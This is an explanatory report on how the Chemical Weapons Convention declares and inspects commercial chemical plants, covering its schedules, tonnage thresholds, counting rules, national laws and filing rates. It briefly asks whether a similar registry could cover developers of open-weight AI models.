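# Declaration and inspection of commercial chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and whether AI developers could be registered the same way

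## Why a weapons treaty covers ordinary chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and requires countries that have them to destroy them. It opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997, and 193 countries have joined it. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, pointed out that the treaty combined a ban on an entire class of weapon with measures to stop its spread to new owners. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, implements the treaty.

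Much of that work takes place in commercial industry. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, reports that member countries had destroyed all 72,304 tons of their declared weapons, with the United States finishing last, in July 2023. By August 2025 the organisation had conducted 3,518 weapons-related inspections and 4,891 industrial inspections in more than 80 countries.

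John Walker, a British Foreign Office official who worked on the treaty from 1985, explained in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation* (2024) why it covers the chemical industry. Even if governments destroyed every shell and every weapons factory, the civil chemical industry would still have the basic ingredients. The treaty therefore needed a second set of measures, with no end date, to stop the weapons from coming back.

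Chemicals used as weapons, or to make them, can also have ordinary commercial uses. The OPCW's web page *Controlled Chemicals* gives several examples. Armies have used phosgene and hydrogen cyanide as weapons, and manufacturers use them to make polycarbonate resins, polyurethane plastics and some agricultural chemicals. Triethanolamine is a precursor of nitrogen mustard gas, meaning a chemical that reacts at some stage to form it, and is also in shampoo, bubble bath and household cleaners. Thiodiglycol is a precursor of mustard gas and an ingredient of water-based inks. A treaty that outlawed these chemicals would also have outlawed their use in these products.

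### The general purpose criterion

The negotiators defined a chemical weapon by its purpose. Under Article II of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if their types and quantities fit those purposes. Diplomats and lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are broad: industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not rely on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

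Under the Convention, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Phosgene, for example, is an industrial input in a polycarbonate plant but a weapon in an artillery shell. A plant that holds far more phosgene than its resin lines could ever consume can fail the quantity condition even if its owner professes peaceful intentions. Inspectors cannot see intentions, but they can compare the contents of a tank with production records.

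The definition also covers new chemicals. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that the drafters wanted the ban to cover undiscovered poisons as well as known ones, whenever a permitted purpose could not account for their type or quantity. A new nerve agent can therefore be banned even if it is on no list. But the definition is too broad to help officials decide which of many thousands of factories to inspect, so the treaty also needed lists of chemicals.

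### Three schedules and an unlisted tier

The treaty's annex on chemicals contains three lists, called schedules, of chemicals subject to reporting and inspection. As the U.S. government stressed, Article II, not the schedules, defines what counts as a chemical weapon. If governments took a chemical off a schedule, firms would have less paperwork, but making a weapon out of it would still be illegal.

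Two considerations place a chemical on a particular schedule: the risk it poses to the treaty's aims, and how much civil industry uses it. The approach owes a good deal to Sweden. According to Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a UN institute's guide to the negotiations as they stood at the end of 1989, Sweden proposed in 1985 to sort chemicals into three groups by risk and to give each group its own rules, and the negotiating committee took up the basic idea the following year. The finished treaty has these tiers:

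| Tier | What belongs there | Examples | What Article VI requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals developed or used mainly as weapons, with little or no peaceful use | Ricin (a biomedical research tool); saxitoxin (a standard for calibrating shellfish-poison tests) | Strict limits, including one tonne of production per country per year; systematic inspection and monitoring instruments on site |
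| Schedule 2 | Chemicals that can go into weapons and have some legitimate uses, but not in large commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol; DMMP (a flame retardant) | Data reporting and on-site inspection |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that can go into weapons and that industry makes in large commercial quantities | Phosgene; hydrogen cyanide; triethanolamine | Data reporting and on-site inspection, under lighter rules |
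| Other chemical production facilities | Plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals above a set tonnage | No list of chemicals | Data reporting and "eventual" on-site inspection |

A chemical on Schedule 3 can still be dangerous. Phosgene is there because companies make so much of it for ordinary purposes that the Schedule 1 rules, with their one-tonne ceiling, would shut down the industries that depend on it. As Walker noted, the rules become less strict from each schedule to the next. Their strictness depends on the chemicals' commercial importance as well as their danger.

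Unlike the other tiers, the bottom tier has no list of chemicals. It covers "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), which are sites that make discrete organic chemicals that appear on no schedule. Discrete organic chemicals are single, identifiable carbon compounds, with certain exclusions, and they include most of organic chemistry. The tonnage threshold is lower for compounds that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine ("PSF chemicals"). The choice of elements makes sense because sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulfur, so a plant that already handles these elements is somewhat closer to weapons chemistry than one that does not.

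The treaty covers these sites because of their equipment and the skill of the people who run it. The OPCW describes them as facilities that may be capable of manufacturing materials related to chemical weapons. A firm can appear in this tier every year without ever having handled a scheduled chemical, and being listed does not place it under suspicion. Governments have declared thousands of such sites.

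### States, their national offices and the OPCW

The Convention places its duties on countries, which it calls States Parties, so a chemical company has no direct obligation to the OPCW. Its government must make the treaty's prohibitions binding on people and firms, with criminal penalties, and must gather the information the treaty requires. Each State Party designates a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW and other countries on its behalf. In Britain, as Walker described, the government does not normally ratify a treaty until Parliament has passed the laws needed to carry it out. Many other countries joined the Convention before passing such laws and have needed technical help with them ever since.

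Four states remained outside the treaty as of September 2025. Israel had signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not signed.

The OPCW has three organs. The first is the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has one vote. It normally meets once a year and decides matters of substance by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. The Conference elects a smaller Executive Council, which reviews compliance questions between sessions. The third organ, the Technical Secretariat, is the permanent staff, including the inspectors, and is led by a Director-General. Member states fund the organisation roughly in proportion to their UN dues. The treaty also requires the OPCW to use the least intrusive method of verification that works and to request only the information it needs, limits that industry had pressed for.

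### How unlisted plants came into the treaty

Governments negotiated the Convention in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva. For years they disagreed mainly over whether foreign inspectors could enter any site. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union and its allies accepted some inspection of weapons destruction, but they resisted inspections to check that civil industry was not making weapons. They argued that the intrusive American proposals would disturb peaceful economic activity. Their position changed quickly in 1986 and 1987, which made inspections of private factories a real prospect. The Western chemical industry, which had shown little interest in the talks, then began to follow them closely.

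By 1989 the draft convention had its three schedules of chemicals, but Bernauer recorded several gaps that worried delegations. It provided for no routine inspection of plants handling Schedule 3 chemicals, and sites that handled no scheduled chemicals fell outside the routine system. Modern multi-purpose plants, which change products often, could also switch quickly from permitted to prohibited production. A government that wanted to make nerve agent secretly might use a pesticide plant for a few weeks instead of building a weapons factory. A system that tracked only scheduled chemicals would miss that plant as long as its ordinary products were unscheduled.

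One early proposal was a fourth list, of highly toxic substances that were not yet used as weapons but might be. Western countries disliked it because it could have covered chemicals that pharmaceutical and research laboratories handle, and it was dropped.

In 1988 West Germany proposed instead that each country send the Technical Secretariat a national register of chemical plants above a certain production capacity. The Secretariat would pick plants at random and send inspectors at short notice. They would spend a few hours there with portable instruments, checking only whether the plant was making scheduled chemicals that it should have declared. The inspection would go deeper only if they found some. West Germany tried the method at home in June 1989 and reported that it worked. It had some reason for confidence, because it was the only country where such inspections were not new. The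 Western European Union, a defence alliance, had been inspecting West German chemical firms since 1956.

Critics objected that somebody would first have to define "the chemical industry", and that random selection might send inspectors to thousands of irrelevant plants. Some feared that the Secretariat would lose its reputation for impartiality if it chose its own targets. A government that intended to cheat could also leave a plant off the register. In 1989 Britain proposed instead that member states request the visits, within quotas, and be allowed to name any site, civil or military. Many delegations thought this too similar to the challenge inspections already in the draft, which one country can demand of another when it suspects a violation. The United States at first called it a mistake to design extra procedures before the challenge rules were complete, but soon supported both proposals.

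The chemical industry supported a ban but had reservations about inspection. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members accounted for about 90 per cent of American chemical manufacturing, endorsed the treaty in October 1987. In the same statement it opposed any expansion of the planned checks on industry and said that no routine system could be foolproof. Firms expected extra work and cost, and feared that inspectors would take process designs, production plans and customers' names. Argentina, Brazil and India, whose chemical industries were still growing, also raised confidentiality. At a conference in Canberra in September 1989, attended by 66 governments, representatives of the world's chemical industry jointly backed a ban for the first time. Bernauer found that Western firms apparently favoured the short random visits, and suggested a motive: the more days an inspectorate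 with a limited budget spent at unlisted plants, the fewer it would have for Schedule 2 plants, where the firms had most to hide from competitors.

Some concern about trade secrets remained. In a 1993 background paper for two US congressional intelligence committees, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, called the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting trade secrets unavoidable. It thought companies could reduce the risk by preparing in advance.

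Negotiators had still not settled the coverage of unlisted plants in the last weeks of the talks. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), the committee's chairman called it the most difficult question in industry verification and summed up the rival camps by their slogans: "deep and narrow", "broad and shallow", and "nothing beyond Schedule 3 facilities". Twelve states, including China, India, Iran, Egypt, Pakistan and Mexico (UN, 1992), had submitted a paper on the industry rules in June 1992, and the chairman took the core of his Schedule 3 regime from it.

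For unlisted plants he chose a "broad and shallow" approach, then reduced its requirements further. Governments would submit a simple list of sites with some basic data, and could ask the Technical Secretariat for help in compiling it. Only sites above a high tonnage would be listed, though the threshold was lower for plants making PSF chemicals. Inspectors would concentrate on those plants and have only limited access. Inspections would not start until the fourth year after entry into force, which began in the spring of 2000, unless the Conference of the States Parties reviewed the experience so far in the third year and decided otherwise. The odd word "eventual" in Article VI comes from this arrangement.

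The delay reflected the chairman's conclusion that nobody could settle in advance, on paper, how to inspect so many different kinds of plants. He described the resulting industry regime as "not excessively ambitious in its verification goals". But he was also unwilling to drop the tier. He thought a wide list would build confidence among governments, and that without this confidence there would be little basis for the freer trade in chemicals and greater technical cooperation that the treaty also promised. That promise mattered a great deal to developing countries, many of which resented Western export controls. The broad list was therefore both a security measure and part of a bargain about trade, and governments agreed to keep it before they knew how the inspections would turn out.

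### The question for AI models

The comparable question about AI requires three terms. A model's weights are the numerical parameters it acquires in training, and a developer releases *open weights* when it publishes them so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. *Fine-tuning* is the further training of an existing model, and a fine-tuner is a person or firm that does it. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), and it is the closest thing in AI to a plant's yearly tonnage. Many people and firms have open-weight models for ordinary reasons, as they do triethanolamine, and a few of them might use the models to do harm. Could governments build a registry for widely held models like the one for chemical plants, with brief declarations from the many developers and fine-tuners above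 some threshold, and inspections of a few?

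## Which plants must be declared

The rules for the two lightest tiers are in the Convention's Verification Annex, in Part VIII for Schedule 3 chemicals and Part IX for OCPFs. Both parts set two kinds of threshold, measured in tonnes a year. A government must report any site above the *declaration threshold*, and inspectors may also visit sites above the *verification threshold*.

Some thresholds apply to a whole plant site and others to a single plant. A *plant site* is a factory under one operator's control, including its offices, warehouses and laboratories. A *plant* is a relatively self-contained building or area within the site. A *unit* is the set of equipment needed to make a chemical, and a plant can hold several. Plants and units can be hard to tell apart in practice. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013*, a non-binding guide for National Authorities revised in 2022, generally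 advises counting a building with several equipment set-ups as one plant.

### The thresholds

An official who has a site's production figures can decide in three steps:

1. Look for Schedule 3 chemicals. If the site made more than 30 tonnes of one of them last year, or expects to next year, declare it under Part VIII. Above 200 tonnes, inspectors may visit.
2. Add up all the unscheduled discrete organic chemicals that the site synthesised last year. If the total is above 200 tonnes, list the site under Part IX. Inspectors may visit any site that passes this test.
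3. Check each plant for PSF chemicals. If one plant made more than 30 tonnes of a single PSF chemical last year, list the site under Part IX, even if its total in step 2 was too low. If a plant made more than 200 tonnes of one, inspectors may visit.

A site that meets the tests in both parts must appear in both declarations. The table adds Schedule 2 for contrast.

| Tier | Activity that counts | Declare above (per year) | Open to inspection above (per year) | Years that count |
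|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg | Any of the last three, or the next |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne | Any of the last three, or the next |
| Schedule 2: precursors | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | Any of the last three, or the next |
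| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes of one chemical | 200 tonnes | The last or the next |
| OCPF: all unscheduled discrete organic chemicals | Production by synthesis | 200 tonnes in total at the site | 200 tonnes in total at the site | The last |
| OCPF: PSF chemicals | Production by synthesis | 30 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | 200 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | The last |

The inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold for Schedule 2 chemicals and less than seven times for Schedule 3. For ordinary organic chemicals the two thresholds are the same, so any site that produces enough to be declared is also open to inspection. India's National Authority, the NACWC, tells firms on its web page *Thresholds* that inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds, but this is true only of Schedule 2.

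The separate inspection threshold for PSF plants adds very little. A PSF chemical is itself a discrete organic chemical, so a site that makes more than 200 tonnes of one will normally already exceed the 200-tonne threshold for the site's total output. The 30-tonne declaration threshold has more effect because it requires small specialised sites to be declared, although inspectors cannot routinely visit those whose total output is 200 tonnes or less. For larger sites, the Technical Secretariat learns from the declarations how many PSF plants there are, and Part IX directs inspectors to concentrate on those plants.

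The Schedule 3 inspection rule applies to sites that make more than "200 tonnes aggregate of any Schedule 3 chemical", so it is not entirely clear whether it covers a site making 120 tonnes each of two such chemicals. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) explain Britain's declaration form, on which firms state whether a site made more than 200 tonnes of "a Schedule 3 chemical". This wording suggests that British officials count each chemical separately.

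### Why phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine lower the threshold

Part IX does not explain why these three elements were chosen, but the history and the schedules suggest it was for their link with known weapons. According to the OPCW's *Convergence of Chemistry and Biology* (2014), a report by a working group of scientific advisers, the negotiators of the late 1980s thought mainly about the processes that had produced known chemical weapons, most of them nerve and blister agents. In those years, countries held trial inspections at multi-purpose plants and at plants making organophosphorus pesticides, which are chemically related to nerve agents, according to Mathews's *Other Chemical Production Facilities Inspections* (2008), a talk given during the treaty's second review conference.

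The schedules show the same pattern. Of the 17 entries in Schedule 3, 13 are precursors, and ten of those contain phosphorus or sulfur.

A rule based on elements covers compounds that nobody had invented when the treaty was drafted, and a firm can comply with it without revealing what its product is. But it is only a rough guide to danger. It covers many harmless drugs, dyes and pesticides, and it does not single out some dangerous chemicals, such as nitrogen mustard, which contains none of the three elements. A plant whose ordinary products resemble nitrogen mustard more than sarin is listed only if its total output is above 200 tonnes.

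### What counts as production

The treaty defines production as forming a chemical through a chemical reaction. A firm that only blends purchased active ingredients into a finished pesticide is therefore not producing chemicals under the treaty, though it may call itself a pesticide producer. The OPCW cites this confusion as a common reason governments declare sites that need not be declared.

A factory does not have to declare its site merely because it uses a Schedule 3 chemical. A cosmetics factory could use 500 tonnes of triethanolamine a year without declaring, whereas a factory that used just over a tonne of thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 precursor, would have to declare. Governments report national import and export totals for each Schedule 3 chemical above 30 tonnes a year, but these totals do not identify the firms that bought the chemical.

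In 2004 the Conference of the States Parties decided that production of a Schedule 3 chemical includes material that a plant makes and uses up without isolating it, as long as the chemical is stable enough that the plant could have isolated it. A plant that pipes phosgene straight into its next reaction must therefore include that phosgene in its production total.

For ordinary organic chemicals, the Conference adopted counting rules in 1997 to avoid adding up every step of a long synthesis. Within one plant, only the final product counts, or the last intermediate if the final product is not a discrete organic chemical. But if one plant sends an intermediate to another on the same site, both the intermediate and the product made from it count. Suppose a site makes 120 tonnes of an intermediate and turns it into 110 tonnes of product. If it does this in one plant, the total is 110 tonnes and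 the site does not have to be declared. If it carries out the same two steps in separate plants, the total is 230 tonnes and the site is declarable and open to inspection.

#### Biological processes

Many firms now make chemicals with microbes or enzymes. In 1997 the Conference decided that "production" of scheduled chemicals includes biochemical and biologically mediated reactions. Part IX of the Verification Annex, which covers other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), applies to chemicals "produced by synthesis", and the OPCW's definitions for OCPFs, as revised in 2022, contain no similar rule on biological processes.

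The OPCW's scientific advisers concluded in their 2014 report that the phrase should cover any process designed to form a chemical substance, which would include fermentation. They expected biological processes to account for about 10 per cent of chemical production by volume by 2020, so a narrow reading would leave out a growing share of the industry. Under a broad reading, a distillery making more than 200 tonnes of ethanol a year would have to be declared, because ethanol is a discrete organic chemical. The advisers recognised this and suggested that exemptions for facilities such as makers of alcoholic drinks and biofuels could be scientifically justified.

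This was advice that only governments could adopt. The advisers had approved the report at their 21st session, and the OPCW's work on "production by synthesis" was still on their agenda at the 24th. Without an agreed rule, two countries could treat identical fermentation plants differently.

### Exclusions

Part IX exempts sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons (compounds of only carbon and hydrogen), so many oil refineries and basic petrochemical works need not be declared. A site loses this exemption if it synthesises any other discrete organic chemical, and its hydrocarbons then count towards its total output. For example, a refinery that makes 50,000 tonnes of hydrocarbons a year is exempt, but if it starts to make five tonnes of some other organic compound, it must declare output in the highest range. The OPCW reports that some National Authorities and plant staff have misunderstood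 this rule and left hydrocarbons out of the total.

Several other exclusions come from the definition of a discrete organic chemical:

- Oxides and sulfides of carbon, such as carbon dioxide, do not count, and neither do metal carbonates or compounds of carbon and a metal alone.
- Polymers do not count, but the small molecules from which they form (monomers) do. A plastics plant that buys its monomer is off the list, and one that synthesises more than 200 tonnes of monomer on site is usually on it.
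- Sulfuric acid contains no carbon, so it is not a PSF chemical, although firms often report it as one.
- Sodium cyanide does count, although chemists generally class it as inorganic.

The treaty required governments to declare a mixture containing a low concentration of a Schedule 3 chemical only where the chemical's total weight and ease of recovery posed a risk, and it left the details to the Conference. In 2000 the Conference set a fixed threshold instead, exempting mixtures that contain 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical. Above 30 per cent, only the weight of the chemical counts, so 100 tonnes of a mixture with 40 per cent triethanolamine counts as 40 tonnes.

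Such a cut-off is simple to apply but produces odd results. None of the 300 tonnes of the chemical in 1,000 tonnes of a 30 per cent mixture counts towards the declaration threshold, but the 31 tonnes in 100 tonnes of a 31 per cent mixture do count, and exceed it. The UK government applies the exemption only if the concentration never exceeded 30 per cent during the operation, so a firm that makes a concentrated product and then dilutes it must still count it.

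The limit is also 30 per cent for Schedule 2 precursors, but 1 per cent for Schedule 2 toxic chemicals. Mixtures containing between 1 and 10 per cent of these toxic chemicals are exempt as long as the yearly amount stays below the inspection threshold. Discrete organic chemicals have no exemption for low concentrations.

### Two worked examples

The UK government's guidance describes a site where three separate plants make 20, 5 and 15 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical. Each plant is below the 30-tonne declaration threshold, but together they make 40 tonnes, so the firm must declare all three, with a separate record for each. In a second example, the plants make 10, 5 and 6 tonnes, a total of 21, so the firm submits nothing.

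Britain adds up the output of the whole site. The treaty can also be read more narrowly, since it applies to sites that "comprise one or more plants which produced" more than 30 tonnes. If at least one plant must pass 30 tonnes by itself, the 40-tonne site does not have to be declared. The OPCW uses this plant-by-plant method for PSF chemicals, where the treaty's wording is almost the same. If the three British plants had made 20, 5 and 15 tonnes of a PSF chemical, none of them would be a PSF plant, and a site with no other organic output would not be on the list.

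For Schedule 3 the British reading seems better. The inspection threshold applies to a site's total output, so it makes sense to measure the declaration threshold the same way. Otherwise a site with eight plants, each making 28 tonnes, would make 224 tonnes in total, enough for an inspection, but would have no duty to declare. The difference between the readings matters little for the 40-tonne site, which is too small for a routine inspection on either one. But it means that the same figures in two national declarations may represent different amounts of industry.

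The second example is an invented site. One plant makes 150 tonnes of a single PSF chemical, and other plants make 180 tonnes of other organic chemicals. A manager who treats these as two separate categories would conclude that the site is declarable, because 150 is more than 30, but closed to inspectors, because neither figure is above 200. That conclusion is wrong. PSF chemicals count towards the site total, which is 330 tonnes, so inspectors may visit. The OPCW describes this confusion as a common problem. Small changes to the site's output change the result:

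| Output last year | Site total | On the list? | Open to routine inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 tonnes of one PSF chemical at one plant; 180 tonnes of other organics | 330 tonnes | Yes, on both tests | Yes |
| 150 tonnes of one PSF chemical at one plant; 40 tonnes of other organics | 190 tonnes | Yes, on the PSF test only | No |
| Six PSF chemicals, 25 tonnes of each, at one plant; 180 tonnes of other organics | 330 tonnes | Yes, on the site total only | Yes |
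| Six PSF chemicals, 25 tonnes of each, at one plant; no other organics | 150 tonnes | No | No |

In the third case, the declaration would show no PSF plants, although the site makes as much PSF material as in the first. The 30-tonne test applies to each chemical separately, so a plant dedicated to one product is more likely to meet it than a versatile plant that makes small batches of different chemicals. This is odd, because the tier was created partly out of concern about multi-purpose plants.

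### What the declaration contains

The two tiers require quite different amounts of detail.

| Information | Schedule 3 site | OCPF |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Name, owner or operator, precise location | The same |
| Plants | Name, location within the site and main activities of each declarable plant | Approximate number, with a separate count of PSF plants |
| Products | Name, structural formula and registry number of each Schedule 3 chemical above 30 tonnes | No names; main activities of the site, by product group |
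| Output | A range for each chemical: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, or more | A range for the site: under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000, or more. Another for each PSF plant: under 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, or more |
| Purpose | Immediate use in the process, storage for use on site, or transfer to other industry | Not required |
| Next year's production | Required | Not required |

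OCPF declarations identify products only by three-digit product group codes. One code covers insecticides, weedkillers, fungicides and disinfectants, and another covers medicinal and pharmaceutical products. An official in The Hague can learn that a site makes pesticides and has two PSF plants, but not which pesticides it makes, or even whether those pesticides contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. The declaration also omits customers, equipment and production capacity.

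For Schedule 3 plants, a government must declare past production within 90 days after the year ends and expected production at least 60 days before the next year begins. It must report certain later additions at least five days before the work starts. These include a new plant that will pass the threshold, another Schedule 3 chemical at a declared plant, a new purpose, or a rise into a higher output range. Advance notice helps the Technical Secretariat plan inspections for when a plant is running. For OCPFs, it has only last year's figures, and a multi-purpose plant may be making other products by the time inspectors arrive.

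No tonnage threshold applies to past production for weapons. When a country joins the treaty, it must declare every site that has produced a Schedule 3 chemical for weapons at any time since 1 January 1946.

### What broad ranges and tonnage thresholds gain and lose

Broad ranges protect trade secrets because a competitor could use a plant's exact output to estimate its costs and market share, but could learn little about either from a range of 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. The treaty adds further protection when a member state requests data on declared Schedule 3 plants. The Technical Secretariat sends it the plants' names, locations and main activities, and the names of the chemicals, but does not have to pass on the output ranges or the purposes.

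The ranges also reduce paperwork, because a firm whose output rises from 2,000 tonnes to 3,000 doesn't have to amend its declaration. The saving is smaller where the national office asks for more detail than the treaty requires. The UK government asks firms for the actual tonnage of each Schedule 3 chemical they made, so for British firms the ranges do more to limit disclosure abroad than to reduce paperwork.

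The declared ranges are too broad to account for materials accurately. A plant's output of a Schedule 3 chemical could grow from 11,000 to 99,000 tonnes without leaving its range, and the declaration would not reveal a few hundred tonnes diverted to another use. Schedule 2 sites declare quantities to three significant figures, and one stated aim of their inspections is to check that nobody has diverted the chemicals. The treaty sets a narrower aim for inspections of Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, which is to check that activities match the declaration and that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present. Broad ranges are adequate for those checks.

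Sparse declarations also lead to wasted inspections. The OPCW can seldom tell from an OCPF form whether a site needed to be declared, so it usually discovers a mistaken declaration only when inspectors arrive. Misreading the rules, such as by counting polymers or blending as production, has caused a large share of unnecessary OCPF inspections. As a partial remedy that does not require product names, the OPCW now asks governments to choose the code for the activity that makes a site declarable instead of the code for its end product. It has also marked the codes that normally indicate a site that need not be declared, including those for plastics, so that officials can query these entries before sending a team.

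A different weakness of tonnage thresholds is that they measure the scale of ordinary business. This makes them easy to apply, since any firm knows roughly how much it sold, and it spares small laboratories and workshops. But 30 tonnes is a lot of a dangerous chemical, given that the treaty limits a whole country to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals. The mismatch is greatest for toxins. The OPCW's scientific advisers thought biological methods might be effective for making weapon-sized quantities of toxins that can kill an adult in microgram doses. Production on that scale would fall below any threshold set in tonnes.

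Last year's output also does not show what a plant could make this year. In 1988 West Germany proposed a register based on production capacity, but the finished treaty counts actual production. Output is easier to check against sales records, and the capacity of a multi-purpose plant depends on which product its owner intends to make. But a large, well-equipped PSF plant that stood idle all last year has no output to declare, so unless the site qualifies through its other products, the site drops off the list even though the equipment is still there.

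## How governments gather declarations and trade figures

The Convention binds only governments, so each government needs a national law that makes firms report to it. Its National Authority combines the firms' figures, and the government files the result in The Hague. Declarations of the past year's activities, including the updated list of OCPFs, are due by the end of March.

### National laws

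Most countries now have a law of this kind. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 166 of the 193 member states had reported one by July 2025. The other 27 had no such law or had not reported one. In 130 of the 166, the law covered all of the OPCW's "initial measures", the minimum for a country with no declarable plants. These measures include definitions, controls on scheduled chemicals, criminal penalties that also apply to citizens abroad, and a National Authority. Every member state except Somalia had a National Authority.

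A country with declarable plants needs further powers, such as the power to demand production figures from firms. By July 2025, 118 countries had reported full rules for OCPF declarations and 15 had reported partial ones, compared with 96 and 16 in 2013. Although only 80 countries had declared any OCPFs, some countries with declarable plants have not reported adopting any of the further measures, while others have adopted the rules without declaring any plants.

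These figures rely on governments' own accounts. In 2025, 136 governments answered the OPCW's questionnaire, and the OPCW generally kept the previous entry for the rest. Only nine of the 27 states without a reported law replied. Some governments told the OPCW that they lacked a full overview of their relevant laws, and other ministries do not always inform the National Authority when they change one.

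National laws are also slow to reflect changes in the treaty. In 2019 the Conference of the States Parties amended Schedule 1, and the changes took effect in June 2020. Five years later they applied in the national law of 82 countries, and another 12 were working on this. The other 99 had either not acted or not informed the OPCW.

### How three countries collect the figures

Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 applies to companies, universities and individuals. A small office in the energy ministry acts as the National Authority and contacts about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). These organisations enter their figures in a secure online database. Regulations under the Act also require producers to identify themselves, even if the office has not written to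 them. Knowingly giving false information is punishable by up to two years in prison.

Most British paperwork covers small quantities and trade. In 2025, 66 organisations declared production of discrete organic chemicals above the thresholds, nine declared Schedule 2 activities and none declared Schedule 3 production. But 253 organisations reported smaller amounts, which the office adds up into national totals. Britain sets no minimum for these reports, so a trader who imports a single drum of a Schedule 3 chemical has to report it.

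The number of British organisations declaring discrete organic chemicals has fallen by more than half since 1998, when it was 153. Plant closures, lower output or firms that stopped declaring could explain the fall, and the totals alone are not enough to distinguish between these causes.

In the United States, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 provides the legal basis for collecting declarations. The State Department is the National Authority, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security collects the declarations. Firms must work out for themselves whether the rules cover them, and must report the past year's activities by 28 February, which leaves the government about a month to compile the declarations. The 1998 Act set a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for wilfully failing to submit a report and up to $25,000 for obstructing an inspection. The government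 has since adjusted both amounts for inflation. The penalty for failing to report is a minor expense for a large chemical company. Making or using a chemical weapon can bring up to life imprisonment, or the death penalty if someone dies.

India's Chemical Weapons Convention Act of 2000 requires firms to register with the government as well as declare. The duty to register originally covered anyone who made or used a listed chemical, but in 2012 Parliament limited it to those above set thresholds. India's national authority, the NACWC, publishes answers to common questions, such as what an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF) is, to help firms work out whether they have to declare.

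All three systems depend heavily on firms recognising that the rules apply to them. A ministry can write only to firms it already knows about. To find others, officials can search customs records, environmental permits and trade directories, but they rely heavily on other agencies to share their records. The OPCW (2025) reported that customs was one of the main topics when officials from 128 member states met in The Hague in November 2024.

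### How many governments file on time

By the end of 2024, 88 states had declared their activities for 2023, and 68 of them (77 per cent) had met the March deadline, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025). In the next edition, in June 2025, the OPCW reported 83 per cent for 2024, which looked like an improvement.

Most of that apparent improvement came from counting earlier. A state that has not yet filed does not appear in the total, so the percentage falls as late declarations arrive. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) gives later figures, which bring the rate for 2024 back to 77 per cent:

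| Year of activity | Counted on | States that had declared activities | Of these, on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31 December 2024 | 88 | 68 (77%) |
| 2024 | 31 May 2025 | 83 | 69 (83%) |
| 2024 | 31 March 2026 | 90 | 69 (77%) |
| 2025 | 31 March 2026 (the deadline) | 66 | 66 (late filers still to come) |

Even 77 per cent slightly overstates how punctual governments are, because the OPCW counts a whole declaration as on time if a government files one part of it by the deadline.

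Some late declarations matter much more than others. For 2024, Belgium filed one day late, Indonesia filed four months late, and Kuwait filed almost a year late, on 30 March 2026. Punctuality has improved since 2003. The number of states filing late fell from 48 for 2003 to eight for 2018, then rose to 28 for 2019, as declarations for that year were due in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. It was 20 for 2023 and 21 for 2024.

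The delays affect few of the known plants. In its annual report for 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 4,617 declarable OCPFs and 400 Schedule 3 sites, and found that governments had updated the entries for 99.5 per cent of the OCPFs. But this percentage covers only declared plants.

### What a silent state may mean

A government that had no declarable plants or activities in a given year may say so in a *nil declaration*, but the treaty does not require one. For 2024, 90 members declared activities, 11 sent nil declarations, and the other 92 sent nothing.

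Many of these 92 countries probably have no chemical plants above the declaration thresholds. Others may have missed the deadline by a year, or may have plants that their National Authority has not found. The OPCW cannot tell these cases apart. If nil declarations were compulsory, an official in each country would at least have to consider every year whether there was anything to declare, though an official who did not know of a plant would still declare nil.

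The Technical Secretariat can query a state for not declaring activities only if the state has declared them before. It wrote to eight states that had declared activities for 2022 but sent nothing for 2023, and the following year it again wrote to eight. Kazakhstan, for example, is on the OPCW's list of states that filed for 2023, with entries for Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, but is missing from the list for 2024 as it stood in March 2026. Its plants may have closed or fallen below the thresholds, or the government may not have filed. The Secretariat cannot make this comparison for a state that has never declared a plant. Tonga had not submitted the initial declaration required of every state when it joins.

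### Trade in Schedule 3 chemicals

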